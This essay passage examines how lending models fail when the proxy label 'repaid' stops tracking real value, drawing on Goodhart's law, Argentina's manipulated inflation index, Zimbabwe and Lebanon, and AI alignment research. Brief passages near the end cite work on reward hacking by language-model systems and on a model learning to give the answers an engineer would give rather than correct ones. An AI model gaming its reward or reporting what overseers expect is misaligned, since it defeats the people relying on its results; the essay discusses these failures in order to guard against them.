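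At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern tends to break down once authorities try to use it "for control purposes". The remark became known as Goodhart's law. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account, describes it as a throwaway joke based on limited observation, with no deeper theory behind it.

### Which lending failures does the law cover?

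Goodhart's law, which describes what happens when people act on a measure, fits American subprime lending well. Once investors relied on credit scores, lenders stopped interviewing borrowers, and the scores became worse at predicting default. According to the same account, the law contains the core of the Lucas critique but is more general, because authorities who set a target may also change their own behaviour, or go easy on those they regulate, to claim success. A bank that refinances customers on day 85 just to keep its arrears ratio down would be doing something similar.

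The law explains neither the German case nor the American payment pause. Lending to people who repay did not cause the mark to collapse, and a repaid loan would have lost its value even if no bank had ever kept a credit file. In the American case, Congress changed the records to protect borrowers, not to improve the default statistics.

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites a broader version of Goodhart's law by Manheim and Garrabrant, who divide it into four variants. In the regressional variant, choosing the highest scores also selects for luck. In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds in ordinary conditions fails in extreme ones. In the causal variant, raising the measure doesn't advance the goal because the measure never caused it. In the adversarial variant, people game the measure. The extremal variant is closest to what happened in Germany,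 though inflation created the extreme conditions there, not anyone's pursuit of repayment.

Once the label has failed, pursuing it harder can increase a lender's losses. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the proxy further becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Suppose an investor in Lebanon in 2021 can buy any of 100 debts of $50,000. Fifty are owed by residents, who will all repay in full at the official exchange rate, returning $4,500 each at the market rate. The other 50 are owed by non-residents paying in fresh dollars, of whom 40 will repay in full and ten will pay half. Buying all 100 debts returns an average of $24,750 per debt. Buying only the 50 with the best predicted repayment returns $4,500 per debt, because those are the residents' debts.

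In the example with 200% inflation, by contrast, a careful choice of borrowers still reduces the loss, because the label ranks them correctly.

### Training on the real value recovered

The most direct remedy is to change the label. For a loan of L, the training target becomes

U = (1/L) × Σ cₜ × P₀/Pₜ,

where cₜ is the payment in month t and Pₜ is the price level. A value of 1 means the lender got back the purchasing power it lent. The lender then approves applicants whose predicted U is above some minimum, such as 1.05.

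In Germany, this label would have given an early warning. Brunnermeier and colleagues calculate that inflation eroded the debts companies owed in 1917 especially fast when it first accelerated in 1919. Forward exchange rates, by contrast, did not imply a falling mark until mid-1922. The mortgage in Lüderitzbucht, which the landowner tried to repay in 1920, would have scored about 0.15.

The label would also have worked during the American payment pause. The borrower who skipped six payments of $300 on her car loan was "current" in her credit file, but U would not have counted the $1,800 until she paid it. Because U depends on the dates and amounts of payments, a change in how lenders report late loans cannot affect it.

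Changing the label does less for the ranking of borrowers. For one-year loans with a single payment, made in the same month at the same interest rate, the expected value is

E[U | X] = s(X) × (1 + i)/(1 + π),

where s(X) is the share of the debt that borrowers with information X pay on average. Inflation multiplies every borrower's result by the same factor, so the order stays the same. What changes is the level, which tells the lender whether anyone is worth lending to at that rate.

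Pooling loans from different years without separating s(X) from inflation can therefore distort a model's predictions. In Argentina, a personal loan from June 2022 returned 76 per 100 lent if the borrower repaid, and one from September 2024 returned 129. If a bank had lent mostly to shopkeepers in 2022 and mostly to teachers in 2024, a model trained on U could rate teachers as far better customers even though the difference came from the fall in inflation.

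The main objection is that the lender has to decide before π is known. Even with the right label, a German bank using the market's forecast of π would have kept lending until mid-1922. Indexed contracts remove the need for a forecast, but they shift the risk to borrowers whose wages lag behind the index.

A real-value target can also be hard on borrowers. By Mermelstein's figures, an Argentine loan from March 2024 returned 148 per 100 lent if the borrower repaid. A system that maximised U would have scored such loans highly and made more of them, just before household arrears quadrupled.

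### Argentina's disputed price index

A measure of real value is only as reliable as the price index used to calculate it. Argentina's government took direct control of the national statistics institute, INDEC, in January 2007 and fired the people responsible for the consumer price index. Official inflation stayed below 9.7% that year, while expected inflation in surveys reached 30%.

Cavallo (2013), in *Online and official price indexes*, checked official inflation figures using software that recorded prices from supermarket websites every day between October 2007 and March 2011. The online figures were close to the comparable official ones in Chile, where they averaged 3.00% and 3.19% a year, and in Venezuela, where they averaged 27.43% and 29.38%. In Argentina, online inflation averaged 20.14% and official inflation 8.38%.

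Cavallo tested several innocent explanations for the gap between online and official inflation. A second supermarket gave similar results, and so did an index of 597 products that had been under price controls. A basic food basket built with the official method rose 91% online and 31% in the official data. One-third of online inflation was the closest match to the official series, which suggests that somebody was altering the totals rather than the thousands of individual prices.

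A lender using the official index would have mistaken a loss for a gain. Suppose it made a one-year loan of 100 at 15%. The repayment of 115 is worth 106 after adjusting for official inflation, a gain of 6%, but only 96 after adjusting for online inflation, a loss of 4%. The error grows with the length of the loan. Over the whole period, online prices doubled while the official index rose 35%, so a payment at the end would have looked about 48% more valuable than it was.

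Watching the official series for odd movements might not have revealed the problem, because official inflation rose and fell at about the same times as online inflation. At least one clue did appear in March 2008, when farmers blocked roads and food ran short. Online food prices jumped, but the price of the official food basket barely changed.

Some economists thought the government understated inflation to pay less interest on inflation-linked bonds. If so, this was an example of Goodhart's law, in which the index became unreliable because it was used to set payments. Cavallo thinks the government more likely meant to hide what it took for a temporary rise in inflation, then found it harder each year to admit the truth. The index was wrong either way, so the motive hardly matters to a lender.

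Independent figures helped, but the online index covered only supermarket goods, about half of Argentina's consumer basket. Publishing alternatives was also risky. In February 2011, several economists received letters that imposed large fines and threatened jail if they continued. In *Real Time Inflation Measurement*, Cavallo (2021) dates the deception to 2007–2015.

Argentina's index came under dispute again in early 2026. The head of the statistics agency resigned after the government blocked an overdue update to the index, which still tracked fax machines and VHS tapes, according to The Rio Times' *The Thermometer War*. An outdated basket is a much milder problem than invented totals, but it can also bias the label. A lender could calculate U with the official index, an online index and the market exchange rate, and investigate when the results differ widely.

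### Training on more than one regime

A lender can also train on loans from several regimes, or give the model inflation and unemployment as inputs, so that its predictions change with the economy. This helps most when borrowers' behaviour changes and the new conditions resemble something in the training data.

Tan's mortgage study provides some of the best recent evidence that a model can sometimes work in conditions outside its training range. The most successful version adjusted its use of payment histories according to unemployment and house prices. Its training data covered only unemployment between 4.4% and 5.6% and rising house prices, yet it still improved predictions when unemployment reached 10% and house prices fell 13% in a year.

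However, a lender using the usual test, a random sample of loans from all years, would have picked the wrong version. On that sample, adding the two series as ordinary inputs raised AUROC by 0.017, slightly more than the successful version's 0.013–0.014, but on crisis loans it made the model slightly worse. When Tan replaced the economic series with the calendar date, the model again did well on the random sample, but its AUROC on crisis loans fell by 0.021–0.046. A lender therefore has to test on a regime that the model was not trained on, and it may not have data from one to set aside.

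Extrapolation is unreliable because many formulas fit the same past. Suppose a lender has records only from years with inflation between 2% and 6%. Borrowers had a 5% risk of default when inflation was 4%, and each extra point of inflation lowered the log-odds of default by 0.05. A logistic regression extends that trend, so at 200% inflation it predicts a risk of about 3 in a million. A decision tree makes the same prediction for any inflation rate above its last cut-off, about 4.5%. The two models nearly agree on every loan in the records, so the lender cannot tell from those records which model is right, or whether both are wrong.

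Argentine lenders faced this problem in 2024. Their recent records came from years when inflation kept making instalments easier to pay, so they had few examples of how borrowers repay when inflation drops from 25% a month to under 2%. In Zimbabwe, even a long history might not have helped. The black-market premium on cash dollars showed that something was wrong, but a model could not have predicted from any economic series that a regulation would convert dollar debts one to one into local currency on 22 February 2019.

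*Modelling the term-structure of default risk under IFRS 9* (2025) uses economic conditions to predict how South African home loans move into and out of default. The predictions are for IFRS 9, an accounting standard that makes banks set money aside for expected losses. The paper states that its models rely on past relationships remaining stable, and acknowledges that they may not after structural economic shifts, new regulations or unfamiliar behaviour such as that seen during Covid-19.

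If the training target is still "repaid", a model that predicts perfectly in every regime will also still ignore what the repayment is worth.

### Stopping when outcomes diverge

A lender can keep repayment as the training label but also track other outcomes, such as real value recovered and borrower hardship. If repayment stops being a good guide to those outcomes, the lender stops automatic approvals and has staff decide on applications.

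*Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on AI models for legal reasoning, proposes two measures of divergence between a proxy and the true reward. One is their correlation over a recent window, which should be close to 1 when the proxy is reliable and drift towards 0 or below when it is not.

This measure could reassure a lender that is losing money. In the earlier example, 95% of borrowers repay under both 30% and 200% inflation. Within either year, every repaid loan returns the same amount and every default returns half as much, so the correlation between "repaid" and real value is exactly 1. If the window contains equal numbers of loans from both years, the correlation falls to about 0.27. Once all the loans in the window come from the year of 200% inflation, it returns to 1. The alarm would therefore sound during the change, then stop while the lender was losing 48% on its loans.

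The other measure, the regret gap, compares levels:

Rₜ = [Ȳₜ − Ȳ₀] − α × [Ūₜ − Ū₀].

Here Ȳ is the average of the proxy (the share of loans repaid), and Ū is the average real value recovered. The constant α converts one into the other, using an early period when they moved together. At 30% inflation, each percentage point increase in the share repaid adds about 0.62 to the average recovery per 100 lent. At 200% inflation, the average recovery falls from 120 to 52, equivalent to a fall of 110 percentage points in the share repaid. The lender loses more than it would at 30% inflation if every borrower defaulted. The actual share has not changed, so the regret gap is 1.1 and remains at that level.

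A measure of hardship belongs on the list, as Hungary's franc loans show. Borrowers mostly kept paying but cut their everyday spending by almost as much as their payments rose, so both arrears and recoveries could look reassuring. Instalments as a share of income would have shown the strain. In Argentina, the real burden of loans from early 2024 was higher than expected well before arrears rose.

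The lender should decide in advance what will stop automatic approvals, because staff under pressure to lend can usually find a reason to dismiss an alarm. Shoeibi and colleagues pair their preset rules with suggested responses. For example, if a simple recalibration would fix most of the error, they suggest testing one before retraining. If the error remains and a new model does much better, they suggest retraining or escalating. They have not tested whether these are the right responses. A lender could add a rule that stops new fixed-rate loans when average real recovery falls below 90 per 100 lent, whatever the default rate.

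No list of outcomes will be complete. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* cites a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a fixed set of measures must neglect whatever the set leaves out. If a bank paid its managers for low hardship scores, they might favour customers whose hardship is difficult to measure, such as people paid in cash. Hardship therefore works better as an alarm than as a target. False alarms do harm too, since each one denies credit to people who would have repaid.

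### Treating the stated goal as evidence

Designers usually write a goal with particular conditions in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a system should treat the stated reward as evidence about what its designers want, not as the definition of it. The paper's example is a robot crossing a grid to reach a target. Its designer prefers dirt paths to grass and never thinks about lava, because the training maps have none. A robot that follows the stated reward literally may drive straight through lava. A robot that takes the training maps into account can infer that "avoid lava" would have led to the same behaviour there, so the designer may well have wanted that.

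The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in training:

P(stated reward | true goal) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is how much of the true goal the stated reward achieves in training, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' theorem then turns this into a probability for each possible goal.

A bank makes one-year loans of 100 at 60% interest while inflation is 30%. It can lend to group A, where 95% of borrowers repay, or group B, where 70% do. The bank tells its system to maximise the share of loans repaid, but the true goal might be loans repaid, real value recovered or late fees collected. The bank could have used any of the three as the stated reward.

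1. Rewarding repayment or real value leads the system to group A. Rewarding late fees leads it to group B.
2. Let V be 1 if the system picks the best group for the true goal and 0 if it does not, and let β be 3.
3. If the true goal is repayment, the chance that the bank states "repaid" is e³/(2e³ + 1), or 49%. It is also 49% if the true goal is real value, because both rewards lead to group A.
4. If the true goal is late fees, the chance is 1/(2 + e³), or 4.5%.
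5. Starting from equal odds, the system now gives repayment and real value a probability of about 48% each, and late fees about 4%.

The instruction has nearly ruled out late fees as the bank's goal, but it doesn't settle whether the goal is repayment or real value. That difference matters when inflation rises to 200%. The bank can then make the same fixed-rate loans, make indexed loans at 10% real interest, or buy something that keeps its value. Suppose 90% of indexed borrowers repay in full and the rest pay half. The last column gives the worse of two comparisons with the bank's results in training: each option's repayment rate against 95%, and its real recovery against 120.

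| Option | Share repaid | Real value per 100 | Worse result, as % of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rate loans | 95% | 52 | 43% |
| Indexed loans | 90% | 104.5 | 87% |
| No loans | 0% | 100 | 0% |

A system that takes the repayment label literally chooses fixed-rate loans because they have the highest repayment rate. A cautious system that sets aside late fees as an unlikely goal and maximises the worse result under the remaining goals chooses indexed loans, even without an instruction to account for inflation.

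Whether the system stops lending depends on what it compares each option with. If the bank cannot make indexed loans, fixed-rate loans beat no loans in the table, 43% to 0%, and the system keeps losing money. If the comparison is with doing nothing, fixed-rate loans lose 48 in real value and the system stops lending. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried both kinds of comparison. Comparing with training results worked best in their grid, but they expected the right choice to vary with the situation.

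In experiments, a robot using the method entered lava less often than one that took its reward literally, even when it could not recognise lava directly. The method worked less well when the designer based the reward on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because it then had to infer the goal from behaviour planned on the sorted map instead of the raw observations. A lender that records every loan as either "repaid" or "defaulted" is in a similar position.

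Caution can also make a system avoid good opportunities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. In Argentina, a cautious lender might have treated the disinflation of 2024 as unfamiliar and not made loans that returned 29% in real terms. It would have missed that return, but some households would have avoided debts they could not afford.

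The most serious objection is that the true goal has to be on the list. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, needs only a starting probability for each possible goal and a workable way to update it, but updating can't raise a probability that starts at zero. If the bank's list contained only "repaid within 90 days" and "repaid within 180 days", the system would become confident in one of them and keep lending. A designer who thinks of real value could train on it directly, so the method helps a designer who suspects that real value matters but isn't sure.

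Later work limits the damage without identifying the true goal. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that reward hacking is inevitable when a system uses an imperfect reward to choose among a language model's answers, and offers a way to tune how strongly the system optimises that reward. Such tuning could help the investor in Lebanon, who does better by being less selective, but not a German lender in 1922, who would have lost money on every fixed-rate loan in marks no matter how loosely they chose borrowers.

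### Writing down when the goal holds

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a taxonomy of three proxy errors. Misweighting gives the right quantities the wrong importance. A scope error measures the right thing over too narrow a range. An ontological error substitutes a different quantity for the intended one, as when the label "repaid" stands in for the real value repaid. Adjusting weights cannot correct an ontological error if the intended quantity is not in the model.

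de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that has to replace its whole picture of the world. Its goal refers to things in the old picture, which may not exist in the new one. For example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five. De Blanc's method searches for a translation between the two pictures that lets each predict what the other predicts. If φ translates a new state s into old ones, the value of s is U(φ(s)), averaged over the old states when the translation is uncertain. The method matched the right-hand ends almost exactly and split the middle position about evenly between the two old middle positions, so the agent still went to the right-hand end.

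De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. But one of its requirements is useful for lenders, which is that the translation should depend on how things behave, not on what they are called. Zimbabwe's regulation violated this requirement by translating a US dollar into an RTGS dollar because the banks' books called both "dollars", although the RTGS dollar was worth only about 29 US cents. Germany's supreme civil court met it when it reasoned that a borrower promises to repay money of the same value.

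Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, calls the underlying problem model splintering. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he gives the example of the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light. When they abandoned it, they extended the old results that had relied on it into a new framework. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines the task as safely extending a concept, feature or goal from one setting to a more general one. This can mean generating several possible extensions and having a person choose, as Armstrong's team did when it tested the method on CoinRun.

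After a currency collapse, "repay the loan" can plausibly mean several things. Take a Lebanese household that owes $100,000 in 2021 and earns 3 million lira a month, the same as before the crisis. If the debt keeps its dollar value, which protects the lender, the household owes about 1.7 billion lira at that year's average market rate. If the debt stays at the same number of monthly wages, which protects the borrower, the household owes about 151 million lira, worth only $9,000. A better model of the economy can be used to calculate both amounts, but it doesn't settle who should bear the loss, so somebody needs the authority to choose.

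A lender can prepare by writing down when its label is valid and who may change it. For example, it might use "repaid" only while all of these conditions hold:

- Inflation, by two independent measures, is within five percentage points of the rate the lender assumed when it set its interest rates.
- Borrowers must pay in the currency of the contract, or its market equivalent.
- The rule for counting days late has not changed.
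- No law or agreement lets borrowers pause payments while their loans remain "current".

If any condition fails, automatic approvals stop until a named committee redefines the goal. In Zimbabwe, the currency condition would have failed on the day the regulation took effect. In the United States, the payment condition would have failed in March 2020, long before any borrower's two-year record was complete. The inflation condition covers unexpected falls as well as rises, so it would also have stopped automatic approvals in Argentina in 2024, when inflation fell faster than expected.

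People tend not to write down conditions they cannot imagine failing. German lawyers treated one mark as equal to any other because it always had been. Stopping approvals also prevents losses only on new loans, since a lender cannot keep a parliament from changing what existing borrowers owe.

The power to redefine a goal can also be abused. Zimbabwe's government converted the country's dollar debts while it was a large domestic debtor, and Argentina's government controlled the index that set its own bond payments. Inside a bank, the committee should therefore exclude people whose bonuses depend on the number of loans approved.

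Written conditions also need enforcement from outside the model. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out that even if every training label is correct, a system may learn to give the answers a human engineer would give instead of the correct ones. A lender that trained a model to recognise invalid conditions would not know which of these the model had learned, and the difference could appear as goal misgeneralisation in a new regime. A separate program that checks the conditions and can block approvals is simpler to test.

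### Matching remedies to changes

The remedies differ most in how they handle changes in the recording rule and in the value of a repayment.

| Remedy | Borrowers repay differently | The recording rule changes | A repayment changes in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on real value recovered | Partly: needs new loans to finish | Yes, if the lender keeps payment dates and amounts | Yes, with an honest price index and a good inflation forecast |
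| Train across regimes or add economic inputs | Yes, if conditions resemble past ones | No, unless the model knows the rule | No, if the target is still "repaid" |
| Track several outcomes and stop when they diverge | Yes, after a delay | Yes, if payment data contradict the label | Yes, if the check compares levels as well as correlation |
| Treat the stated goal as evidence | No: it concerns the goal, not the forecast | Only if the list of possible goals includes actual payments | Only if the list includes real value |
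| Write down conditions and who may change the goal | Only if a condition covers repayment behaviour | Yes, as soon as someone reports the change | Yes, if someone thought to include inflation and currency |
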